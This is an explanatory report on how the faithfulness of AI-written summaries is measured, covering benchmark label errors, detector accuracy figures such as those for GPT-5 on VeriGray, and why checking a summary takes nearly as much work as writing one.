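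Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of unfaithful sentences in VeriGray, 3%. Summaries in VeriGray average about five sentences. If Claude's are about that long, only about 15% of them would contain an unfaithful sentence even if none contained more than one, compared with 49% in FaithBench. Ding and colleagues used only some of FaithBench's passages, which could explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the two teams also judged summaries by different standards.

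The largest effect comes from medicine. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write clinical notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations. A second model judged each claim in the notes. When it had to reject anything that nobody had explicitly said, it rejected 35.2% of the claims on average. When it had to accept synonyms and medically reasonable inferences, and could consult reference data on diseases and drugs, it rejected 9.1%. Human annotators rejected 10.4%.

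Some of the claims that only the literal judge rejected were clearly correct, such as one that used the generic name metformin for a drug the patient had called Glucophage. But the researchers, who work at the company Augnito, changed more than the definition. They did not tell the literal judge to look for evidence in every part of the conversation, so it could reject a correct reference to an allergy that the patient had mentioned earlier. Two judges can also reject the same share of claims without rejecting the same claims, so the similar rates of 9.1% and 10.4% are weaker evidence than they seem.

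The lenient rule can also mislead readers, because it allows a note to contain a diagnosis the doctor never named, as long as the symptoms point to it. A patient with burning stomach pain who takes ibuprofen every day may well have an ulcer, but a colleague who later reads "likely peptic ulcer disease" will assume the doctor reached that conclusion.

Researchers can calculate error rates under both definitions if datasets label true additions separately. *RAGTruth* (2024) counts these additions as errors but flags them so users can leave them out. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) similarly distinguishes names that are correct but not in the source from names that are neither correct nor in the source.

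### Detecting unfaithful sentences in VeriGray

In their main test of detectors, Ding and colleagues left out the doubtful sentences and those that stated no fact. They gave each language model the source, the summary, one sentence to judge and a description of the seven classes. They counted the answer as "faithful" if the model chose either of the supported classes and "unfaithful" otherwise.

They reported balanced accuracy and the share of unfaithful sentences caught. Together these give the share of faithful sentences that each detector wrongly flagged. For GPT-5:

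82.5% = ½ × (71.0% + share of faithful sentences accepted)

share accepted = 2 × 82.5% − 71.0% = 94.0%

false-alarm rate = 100% − 94.0% = 6.0%

The same calculation gives the last column of the table.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Faithful sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 6.1% |
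| QwQ 32B | 73.1% | 48.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.5% | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored low because it missed errors. When it flagged a sentence, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, caught three times as many errors but also raised far more false alarms. Some of the difference may therefore come from how readily each model flags a sentence, though R1's higher balanced accuracy shows that it was also better at telling sentences with errors from those without.

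Most detectors scored close to chance on whole summaries in FaithBench. GPT-5 scored much higher on passages from the same collection. This may be because it is a stronger model, because it judged one sentence at a time, or because it didn't have to judge the doubtful cases.

Leaving outside-knowledge statements out of the error count probably helped GPT-5 a good deal, because the models seldom recognised them and mostly classed them as faithful. VeriGray has about 300 unfaithful sentences, of which GPT-5 caught 213, and about 180 outside-knowledge sentences. If those 180 counted as errors and GPT-5 classed them all as faithful, its catch rate would fall from 71% to about 44%. It flagged some of them, so the true rate would be higher, but the definition of an error clearly matters for detecting as well as for writing.

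Seo and colleagues found that ambiguous or mislabeled items can also affect how detectors rank. They collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and judged 159 ambiguous, about a fifth of these mainly because of outside knowledge. After they removed the ambiguous items and corrected wrong labels, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth among nine detectors. On the ambiguous items alone, MiniCheck scored 30.9 out of 100 (F1 averaged over the two verdicts), while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 9.4.

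This doesn't mean that MiniCheck handles ambiguity better, because the researchers looked for ambiguity only where at least one of four large language models disagreed with the benchmark's label. A detector that reasons like those four was bound to do badly on items chosen this way. The two best detectors, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear items but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. This drop is better evidence that the ambiguous items are hard to judge, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

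### What access to web pages changed

Looking up outside facts should help a detector decide whether they support a statement. Ding and colleagues let GPT-5 consult the web pages that their annotators had saved for the outside-knowledge class. They split the pages into 3,030 short passages and, for each sentence, gave GPT-5 the three passages that best matched the sentence's words.

This made little difference on the clear cases, where GPT-5 caught three more unfaithful sentences and raised about 20 fewer false alarms. On the doubtful ones, it was right much more often when it classed a sentence as outside-knowledge, but it found no larger share of the outside-knowledge sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that the detectors don't identify when they are relying on their own knowledge. Web pages wouldn't fix that, since a model that already takes a green jacket to mean a Masters title has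 no reason to class the sentence as doubtful.

The pages were also unusually good to search, because the annotators had saved them as support for these kinds of sentences. A detector searching the open web would find less relevant material, and some of it would be wrong.

GPT-5 with the web pages did better at picking out sentences that hardly needed checking. It classed over 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A person with limited time could concentrate on the rest, but would miss the few errors among the sentences GPT-5 had classed as supported.

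### Comparing GPT-5 as a writer and as a detector

VeriGray measures GPT-5 as both a writer and a detector, but not on the same sentences. As a detector, GPT-5 judged sentences by all the writers, including Qwen3-8B, which had 32% unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 may find its own errors harder to detect, since whatever caused them during writing could also affect its checking.

If the model caught its own errors just as often, it would flag 43 of the roughly 60 unfaithful sentences in every 1,000 it wrote. It would also wrongly flag 47 of the roughly 780 faithful ones. Most of the rest would be doubtful. Counting only the clearly faithful or unfaithful sentences, removing the flagged ones would cut the unfaithful share from about 7% to 2%, but half the removals would be mistakes. If the model caught its own errors less often, a larger share of the removals would be mistakes.

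GPT-5 was also used to check the labels. Before the final review, Ding and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5, on every sentence outside the two doubtful classes. Annotators re-examined each sentence where any model's output differed from the label. People made the final decisions, but labels that conflicted with GPT-5's output got a second look, and DeepSeek-V3 and most of the other detectors were not among the five models. GPT-5's 82.5% comes from the same sentences, so part of its lead over the other detectors may come from this check.

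## When the benchmark label is wrong

If a detector spots an error that the annotators missed, its score goes down. Researchers who rechecked disputed labels have found many such cases. In most of their tests, correcting the labels removed between a fifth and a half of the gap between a strong detector's score and a perfect one. These figures are probably too high, because most of the reviewers could see the models' reasons, and they rechecked only labels that a model had disputed.

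### GPT-4's disagreements with AggreFact

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built the AggreFact benchmark by merging nine sets of labelled news summaries. The labelling methods differed widely. Crowd workers judged sentences for one set, trained annotators marked words for another, and a third used ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers found 100 summaries with opposite labels in different sets and settled the labels by their own judgement. A wrong label on a summary that appeared in only one set would have gone unnoticed.

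Before building SummEdits, Laban and colleagues tested detectors on AggreFact's most recent summaries, and none reached a balanced accuracy of 80%. DAE, a small specialised detector, did best with 76.0%, and GPT-4 scored 73.6%. The researchers then read GPT-4's explanations for the 101 summaries that it rejected but the benchmark's annotators accepted. In 80 cases the explanation identified a real error, although some of these explanations also reported an error that wasn't there.

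We can estimate what those 80 wrong labels cost GPT-4. The test has 1,117 summaries, so they make up about 7% of it. Suppose 60% of the summaries, or 670, were labelled faithful. GPT-4 then accepted 569 of these (84.9%), and its overall score implies that it caught 62.3% of the other 447, or about 278. Moving the 80 summaries to the unfaithful group gives:

faithful summaries accepted: 569 / (670 − 80) = 96.4%

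unfaithful summaries caught: (278 + 80) / (447 + 80) = 67.9%

balanced accuracy: ½ × (96.4% + 67.9%) ≈ 82%

The result is almost the same if the share labelled faithful was 50% or 70%. GPT-4 would gain about nine points but still miss a third of the unfaithful summaries. A perfect detector would have scored about 94% even with the wrong labels, so these 80 labelling mistakes don't explain why no detector reached 80%.

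Laban and colleagues did not check the summaries that GPT-4 accepted. Annotators may have wrongly rejected some of them, which would make GPT-4's score too low, or missed errors in others that GPT-4 also missed, which would make it too high. Accepted summaries are harder to check than rejected ones because the reviewer has no particular claim to look up when the model finds nothing wrong.

### Ratings in the middle of the scale

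DialSummEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, has a different problem. Three annotators rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, so researchers have to turn the ratings into a yes or no before they can calculate balanced accuracy. GPT-4 had the highest balanced accuracy, 68.4%.

GPT-4 did well on the clear cases, accepting only 2% of the lowest-rated summaries and 88% of the highest-rated ones. In between, it accepted 25% of those rated around 3 and 54% of those rated around 4. Whether these decisions count as errors depends on the researchers' cut-off. An average of 4 could mean that all three annotators noticed something trivial, or that two noticed nothing and the third found a serious error. Other detectors had different thresholds. PaLM 2, for example, accepted 79% of the summaries rated around 3.

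Some of the apparent weakness on DialSummEval comes from forcing a yes-or-no verdict on summaries that annotators had placed between faithful and unfaithful. This is one reason SummEdits has yes-or-no labels and leaves out borderline cases.

### Two models against the label

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of check with newer models. The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with little or no reasoning, on 235 news summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval, two older datasets. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models and the label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

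In 21 of the QAGS-C cases, the two models gave the same answer and it contradicted the label. The reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of these (71%), and in 55 of 63 such cases in SummEval (87%).

The reviewers were much more likely to agree that a summary had an error than that it had none. When both models reported an error in a summary labelled faithful, the reviewers agreed in 43 of 44 cases. When both models found no error in a summary labelled unfaithful, the reviewers agreed in only 27 of 40. The annotators may really have missed many errors. But the reviewers could also see each model's reason and the exact words it flagged, and they may have found such specific complaints hard to dismiss.

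The method also favoured the models when the reviewers couldn't agree. A majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers then decided the final label. If the models agreed, their label always won, because one of the two reviewers had also chosen it. This can have settled at most 22 of the 141 cases, because the reviewers agreed on the rest from the start.

A bigger problem is that nobody rechecked the 194 summaries on which the label and both models agreed. The new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C from 86.0% to 90.2%, a gain of 10 summaries. If 5% of the unchecked labels were wrong, each model would lose about 10 summaries, erasing GPT-5 Mini's gain. Scores on FaithBench suggest that detectors share blind spots, so such mistakes are likely.

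### Reviewers who see the model's answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions can change people's labels. Crowd workers assigned topics to excerpts from community conversations about vaccines. One group worked alone, while others saw topics suggested by GPT-4. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each group's majority labels.

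GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the labels. People who saw the suggestions were also more confident, but no faster.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is probably weaker when people check summaries than when they choose topics, which is a subjective task. A reviewer can check a date against the source, for example. But many complaints about summaries are also matters of judgement, and the workers in *STORYSUMM* accepted false complaints, so there is good reason to distrust a corrected score if the reviewers saw the model's answers first.

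Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided this problem by hiding both the original labels and the models' verdicts from the reviewers. They combined the verdicts of four models, including GPT-4, on 160 items from each of four datasets. One dataset was the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues labelled in 2020, and the others covered dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. Two of the researchers then relabelled every item on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label.

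On the BBC summaries, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the labels, and the reviewers found that 16.9% of the labels were wrong. The models were right in about 43% of the disputes, well below the 71% and 87% that Atasoy and colleagues reported. Anchoring could explain some of the difference, as could the use of small open models for two of the four. The models were right more often when they were more confident. Across all four datasets, when they were more than 95% confident in their combined verdict, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

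With the new labels, GPT-4's accuracy across the four datasets rose from 73% to 83%. This is the best evidence that wrong labels hide some of the detectors' ability, because the reviewers didn't know GPT-4's answers. But these researchers also kept every label that the models had agreed with, so the new score may be too high.

Correcting the labels lowered the accuracy of one detector, DeBERTa-v3, from 76% to 73%. The researchers had trained it on the old labels, so it had presumably learned some of the annotators' mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. OpenAI's 2022 study was vulnerable to the same problem.

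### One label for several sentences

A single unsupported sentence is supposed to make a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou asked whether annotators really apply this rule. Suppose a summary of the baking story has three sentences, and only the last, with the wrong pronoun, is unfaithful. If 1 stands for a faithful sentence and 0 for an unfaithful one:

strict rule: the lowest of 1, 1 and 0 is 0, so the summary is unfaithful

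average: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67, so the summary is mostly faithful

An annotator who goes by an overall impression might accept it.

The benchmarks had no labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five open models judge each sentence. They then checked whether the lowest or the average verdict correlated better with the human label for the whole summary. On two of the four benchmarks, the average did better for all five models. With the largest model, Qwen3 32B, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest verdict. On the other two benchmarks, the average did better for only three of the five models, and the differences were mostly small.

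The models' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm is enough to fail a faithful summary under the strict rule. If a model misjudges 10% of sentences, a faithful summary of eight sentences passes only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. The researchers calculated the error rate that would explain the pattern, then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand to measure the models' actual error rates. Every model's error rate was lower than the calculated one. However, the calculation assumes that a model's mistakes are independent, and for one benchmark the measured error rates come from only 28 usable sentences.

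A second check gave more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labelled faithful but in which all five models had rejected at least one sentence. The reviewer, who did not see the labels or the models' output, judged 61 of the 78 rejected sentences unfaithful. But the reviewer was asked to label only the rejected sentences, so could have guessed that the models had rejected them.

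Such summaries made up 2% of those labelled faithful in the part of AggreFact based on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. The figure was 40% in the rest of AggreFact, which includes answers to questions as well as summaries.

A benchmark that labels mostly faithful summaries as faithful penalises a strict detector, because each small error the detector catches in them counts as a false alarm. A detector that averages its sentence scores, as the simpler version of *SummaC* does, would match the labels better but miss more errors.

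### How much of the weakness remains

Besides removing ambiguous items from their 14 fact-checking benchmarks, Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels. Wherever one of their four language models disagreed with a label, a fifth model graded the dissenting model's reasoning. It judged the reasoning sound in 344 disputes. The researchers then read the reasoning themselves and found that the label was wrong in 117 cases and the dissenting model was wrong in 68. The rest were the ambiguous items.

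Some of the wrong labels marked supported summaries as unsupported. Among the items from AggreFact's CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, and the number labelled supported rose from 47 to 62. Laban and colleagues could not have found mistakes like these because they reviewed only summaries that the annotators had accepted.

OpenAI's o1, which was not one of the four models, improved its average F1 from 72.7 to 85.4 out of 100. We can roughly separate the two causes by treating these scores as plain accuracy. At first o1 was right on about 1,272 of the 1,749 items, including about 15 of the 159 ambiguous ones. Without the ambiguous items, its score would be:

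(1,272 − 15) / (1,749 − 159) ≈ 79%

So about half of the gain came from removing ambiguous items and half from correcting labels. The gain from removing items is more doubtful, because an ambiguous item stayed in the test and counted as correct if the models happened to match its label.

The table compares the effect of the corrections. The last column is the share of the gap to a perfect score that they removed.

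| Test | Detector | Score before | Score after | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 fact-checking benchmarks | o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 47% |
| 14 fact-checking benchmarks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 42% |
| Four datasets, reviewers saw no verdicts | GPT-4 | 73% | 83% | 37% |
| AggreFact (estimate) | GPT-4 | 73.6% | about 82% | about a third |
| QAGS-C | GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 30% |
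| QAGS-C | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 69% |
| SummEval (partly estimated) | GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% | 91.0% | 21% |
| SummEval (partly estimated) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 90.7% | 29% |

The figures for SummEval are plain accuracy, and a detector that approved everything would have scored 81.6% before the corrections.

Correcting the labels also raises the scores of weak detectors, but they still don't perform well. In the test by Seo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.0 to 67.2. The models also made real errors. In nearly half of the 68 cases where a model was wrong, it overlooked a detail of the statement it was checking, and in over a third it misread the evidence.

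Wrong labels also probably don't explain the low scores on SummEdits, where annotators agreed closely. GPT-4 scored 82.4% there, almost exactly what it would have scored on AggreFact after the correction. The match may be partly luck, since the two benchmarks contain different kinds of errors, but it suggests that GPT-4 did make many mistakes as a detector.

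## Why checking a summary takes nearly as much work as writing one

Even with corrected labels, detectors miss many errors, possibly because checking a summary takes about as much work as writing one. Researchers disagree about this. Saunders and colleagues wrote that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, but warned that this isn't true of every task. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

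A detector has to understand the source, as a writer does. It also has to look for evidence that may not exist, interpret whatever wording the writer chose, and judge every statement correctly. How difficult this is depends on the length of the source and the style of the summary, and a detector can reduce some of the difficulty by checking statements one at a time or reasoning for longer.

### No short test replaces reading the source

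Checking is much easier than solving when a short test exists. To check a completed sudoku, you only need to confirm that no number repeats in any row, column or box. *Mind the Gap* describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen-2 72B solved small sudokus and then judged its own answers. Only 8.8% of its answers were right, but keeping just the ones it rated highly raised that share by 17 points. Smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, apparently because even checking a sudoku takes some reasoning.

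The 72B model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and judging its own answers raised that by less than one percentage point. According to the researchers, this is because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

Many other tasks have no short test. The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation, where the only real check is to translate the paragraph yourself. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a LessWrong post, explains that people may expect checking to be easier partly because of NP, a class of problems in complexity theory whose solutions are, by definition, easy to check. That definition is little evidence about problems outside NP, such as which fridge would suit you best.

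Summaries have no equivalent of the sudoku test either. Counting shared words doesn't work well when a summary rewords its source freely, as *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, notes about summaries of BBC articles. Looking for names that the source doesn't mention also isn't enough. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024) found that new names accounted for only 5% of intrinsic errors, which are errors in handling what the source says. Looking for new names would catch a larger share of facts added from outside the source, where such names should be more common.

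A language model has to read the source both to write a summary and to check one. To write a 100-word summary of a 2,000-word article, the model reads 2,000 words and produces 100, while to check that summary, it reads all 2,100 and outputs yes or no. A model uses about the same amount of computation for each word it reads or writes, so the two tasks take nearly the same amount of work.

Although checking a summary takes nearly as much work as writing one, it isn't necessarily as difficult. The writer has to decide what matters and fit it into a few sentences, which the detector doesn't have to do. A person checking a single statement may also need to read only one passage, whereas a writer has to read everything to know what to include.

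Recognising a fact can also be easier than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could give the answer. The trivia result seems to conflict with this, but the model there had to judge its own wrong answers, which it presumably rated as plausible.

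When Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and retrained the models, the models gave the new answers but often still accepted the old ones, so they could write correct answers without reliably detecting wrong ones. However, these experiments tested memory, and a model that summarises or checks an article can read the facts in the text.

### Showing that nothing supports a statement

If the source supports or contradicts a statement, a reader can quote one passage to show whether the statement is faithful. There is no such passage for a fabricated statement, so the reader has to check the whole source. For example, if a summary of the baking story said that Mary Berry was writing a cookbook, only reading the full article would confirm that it never mentions one.

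Most statements don't require such a long search because they closely match something in the source. But most of the unfaithful sentences in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* contained information that wasn't in the source, so the hardest statements to check include most of the errors.

Checking only part of a source can leave it uncertain whether a claim is supported. For *PublicHearingBR* (2024), a consultant to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies checked 4,238 opinions that a model had extracted from transcripts of public hearings. For each opinion, the consultant saw only the four transcript passages most similar to it. These passages didn't support 504 of the opinions, or 11.9%. The researchers call this an upper bound on the error rate, because the support may have been elsewhere in the transcript.

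Models have trouble noticing that something is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked which parts were gone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 of only 69.6%, although the texts averaged just 5,000 tokens. Finding an unsupported statement in a summary is similar, since the detector has to notice that something in one text has no match in another. It is probably easier, though, because a summary contains far fewer statements to match.

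*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that fact-checking models were poor at recognising when they had too little evidence to judge a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) reports that a model may treat a claim as refuted when the evidence merely doesn't mention it, unless the prompt rules this out.

Confusing "not mentioned" with "refuted" matters less when checking summaries. As *KnowHalu* (2024) points out, the source is the complete body of evidence, so any detail it doesn't support is an error. A detector that mixes up the two still gives the right verdict, though its explanation will be wrong.

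The search may also be shorter than it seems, because many errors come from misreading a particular passage. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that 83% of the errors in stronger models' summaries came from mishandling the source and 17% from adding an outside fact. For example, the golf article in VeriGray mentions both the record and Camilo Villegas's two holes-in-one, so a detector checking whether he equalled the record can go straight to those lines.

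The difficulty of the search therefore depends on both the error and the length of the source, which matters most for summaries of books.

### The writer chooses what to say

A writer can leave out a confusing passage or copy its wording without interpreting it, but a detector has to judge whatever the writer wrote.

In the VeriGray article about the jet, for example, a writer could safely have repeated the phrase "its airspace". One writer changed it to "Syrian airspace", which left the detector with the difficult task of working out whose airspace the article meant.

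This advantage is limited because a writer that avoids everything difficult will leave out important information. It also depends on the writer identifying which passages are difficult. When a model confidently misreads a sentence, nothing prompts it to copy the sentence or leave it out, but a detector that reads the sentence correctly will catch the mistake.

### Small error rates add up

Because a single error makes a whole summary unfaithful, even a careful writer produces many unfaithful summaries. At GPT-5's rate in VeriGray, about 6% of sentences, and if errors are independent, the share of five-sentence summaries with at least one is:

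1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%

False alarms add up in the same way. As a detector, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 6% of faithful sentences, so it would flag about 27% of five-sentence summaries that contain no errors.

We can combine these rates with the 71% of unfaithful sentences that GPT-5 caught. Out of 1,000 five-sentence summaries, leaving aside sentences that depend on outside knowledge, the results would be:

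| | Detector flags at least one sentence | Detector accepts every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 211 | 55 |
| Faithful summaries | 195 | 539 |

Nearly half of the flagged summaries would be faithful. The detector's balanced accuracy would be about 76% on whole summaries, compared with 82.5% on single sentences.

Much more accurate detectors have the same problem. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), GPT-5 checked sentences about fictional company documents and matched the labels for 96.5% of them. At that rate, it would judge every sentence of a five-sentence text correctly only 84% of the time (0.965⁵). The test was also fairly favourable, because GPT-5 had generated the texts it was checking.

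Errors aren't independent, though. *ANAH* (2024) examined answers written by language models and found that 58.5% of English sentences were wrong if an earlier sentence in the answer was wrong, compared with 14.6% otherwise. If those rates held throughout a five-sentence answer, about 26% of all sentences would be wrong, and 55% of answers would contain an error. If errors were independent and occurred at the same overall rate, 77% of answers would contain one.

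If summary errors cluster in the same way, fewer than 27% of GPT-5's five-sentence summaries would be unfaithful. Clustering also helps the detector, which has to catch only one error to reject a summary. False alarms may cluster too, for example in summaries of confusing articles, and then fewer faithful summaries would be flagged.

Many summaries can be unfaithful even if each has only a few unfaithful sentences. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, 70.3% of 192 conversation summaries contained at least one unfaithful statement, but most types of error, when they occurred, affected only one sentence on average.

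A sentence can also contain several claims, and a small error in one of them is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues found that people judge a sentence as a whole, much as they do when labeling an entire summary, and sometimes accept one that is mostly right. Measured error rates per sentence may therefore be too low.

### Checking one claim at a time

A detector can at least divide up the work by sending each claim to a separate copy of the model. The checks can then run at the same time, and no copy has to keep track of the whole summary.

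The first step is to split the summary into parts that can be checked separately. "Berry announced that he would leave, citing loyalty to the BBC" contains an announcement, a pronoun and a reason. Models do this step well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two researchers examined 410 claims a model had extracted from longer answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 were accurate but unclear without the surrounding text. The model had left out three other claims.

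Splitting a sentence into claims can still remove the error a detector is meant to find. For example, the false statement that the baking show changed channels because Berry was leaving can become two true claims, that the show changed channels and that Berry was leaving, without the false causal link. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting sentences, therefore requires that the claims together cover the sentence's whole meaning.

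Checking claims separately has had mixed results:

- *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent gain for smaller detectors, although the checks cost two to four times as much.
- *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that a small detector caught more errors in summaries when it judged them in segments.
- *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a gain of 4.9 points in balanced accuracy on one dataset when each part of a claim came with its own evidence. When every part came with the same evidence, there was almost no gain, and on another dataset the score fell by 5.2 points.
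- *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model away from the point.

The last two studies are about fact-checking in general, where finding evidence is a bigger part of the task. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit also varies with the length of the text and the strength of the detector.

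False alarms may explain some of the disappointing results. If each of five sentences contains three claims, the detector makes 15 judgements instead of five. With a false-alarm rate of 6% per claim, it would reject 60% of faithful summaries (1 − 0.94¹⁵). To keep that figure at 27%, it would need a rate of about 2% per claim. Splitting sentences into claims therefore helps only if single claims are much easier to judge than whole sentences.

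Some methods combine the verdicts less strictly. The detector in *Factored Verification* (2023) estimates the probability that each claim is correct and multiplies these probabilities. But if a summary has 15 claims that are each 98% likely to be correct, the product is 0.74, so a long summary can look suspicious even when no single claim does.

### Giving the detector more time to reason

Detectors can also spend more computation on each verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models judged other models' answers more accurately when they reasoned first. On a multilingual test, reasoning raised the average score by 8.9 points, to 84.5. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models located and corrected false statements better with reasoning on. Neither study focused on summaries, but DeepSeek's reasoning model also scored much higher than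 its ordinary model on VeriGray.

The benefit depends on the kind of question. In *HalluWorld* (2026), a model could answer some questions by reading the context carefully, but others required it to predict the consequences of an event. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers.

| Model | Careful reading, without reasoning | Careful reading, with reasoning | Consequences, without reasoning | Consequences, with reasoning |
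|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 25.2% |

The researchers suggest that longer reasoning about consequences gave the models more chances to invent plausible steps. Detecting a wrong date mostly takes careful reading, so extra reasoning should help. Extra reasoning may help less with a false claim about why something happened, but a detector can often find the cause in the source instead of predicting it.

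Extra reasoning may help a model less in writing summaries than in checking them. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 wrote directly with ones it wrote after reasoning step by step. Across eight datasets, the average faithfulness score fell with reasoning from 72.2 to 60.9 on one automatic detector and from 34.1 to 33.0 on *SummaC*. The results varied greatly between datasets, and automatic detectors may give higher scores to summaries that stay close to the source's wording. If the difference is real, developers can use reasoning to improve a detector even though it doesn't improve the writer.

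Training is another way to improve a detector. Si and colleagues report that their detector, with eight billion parameters, outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. A detector therefore doesn't have to be as large as the model whose work it checks.

*LLM’s Verification Problem* objects that using a second model as a checker is circular, because if checking is almost as hard as writing, there is no clear reason to trust the checker more than the writer. But the checker can be useful without being more reliable, as long as it makes different mistakes. The objection is much stronger if both models misread the same passages, because the checker will then approve the writer's mistakes.

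### Finding the evidence in advance

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* suggests making checks easier by preparing for them. For example, anyone with an answer key can mark a difficult maths paper. Similarly, GPT-4 did better on SummEdits when it could see the original summary.

The writer could also supply a quotation for each statement, so that the detector doesn't have to search. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with answers to clinical questions. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When another model searched the sections Claude had read for more evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. About three-quarters of the claims without adequate quotations were therefore supported, so a missing quotation isn't a reliable sign of an error. A good quotation still makes a supported claim quick to confirm.

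People can save time by checking several summaries of the same source. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts each spent 30 hours marking unsupported statements in 100 summaries written by doctors. Another 100 summaries, written by models, took each expert 20 hours. The researchers attribute the shorter time to these summaries covering only 20 patients.

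We can use these times to estimate how much of the work was reading. Let *r* be the minutes needed to read one patient's record and *c* the minutes needed to check one summary afterwards:

100*r* + 100*c* = 1,800

20*r* + 100*c* = 1,200

This gives *r* = 7.5 and *c* = 10.5. The true reading time was probably shorter, because the models' summaries also contained fewer errors to mark (114, compared with 286). So even when the experts already knew a patient's record, checking each summary took them at least ten minutes.

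## Why the measured gap between writing and detecting looks small

Even an accurate detector can seem to add little, because a good writer leaves few errors to remove. Researchers also tend to test writers on ordinary articles and detectors on errors that were planted or chosen for their difficulty, which can make detection look worse by comparison. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, using a detector to select, steer or correct summaries removed about 17% to 57% of the apparent errors but sometimes reduced coverage.

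### How much best-of-two can gain

Suppose a share *p* of a model's summaries is faithful. With best-of-two, the detector's choice affects faithfulness only when one summary is faithful and the other isn't, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Let *a* be the probability that the detector then picks the faithful one:

share faithful with best-of-two = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*

gain = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a* − *p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − ½)

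The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Summaries that are faithful | Detector picks correctly 60% of the time | 80% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 12.6 | 21.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A perfect detector adds 21 points when 70% of the writer's summaries are faithful, but less than 5 points when 95% are. The share of errors removed, however, rises as the writer improves. It equals *p*(2*a* − 1), where *p* is the fraction of the writer's summaries that are faithful and *a* is how often the detector picks correctly. A detector that picks correctly 80% of the time removes 42% of the errors of the 70% writer and 57% of those of the 95% writer.

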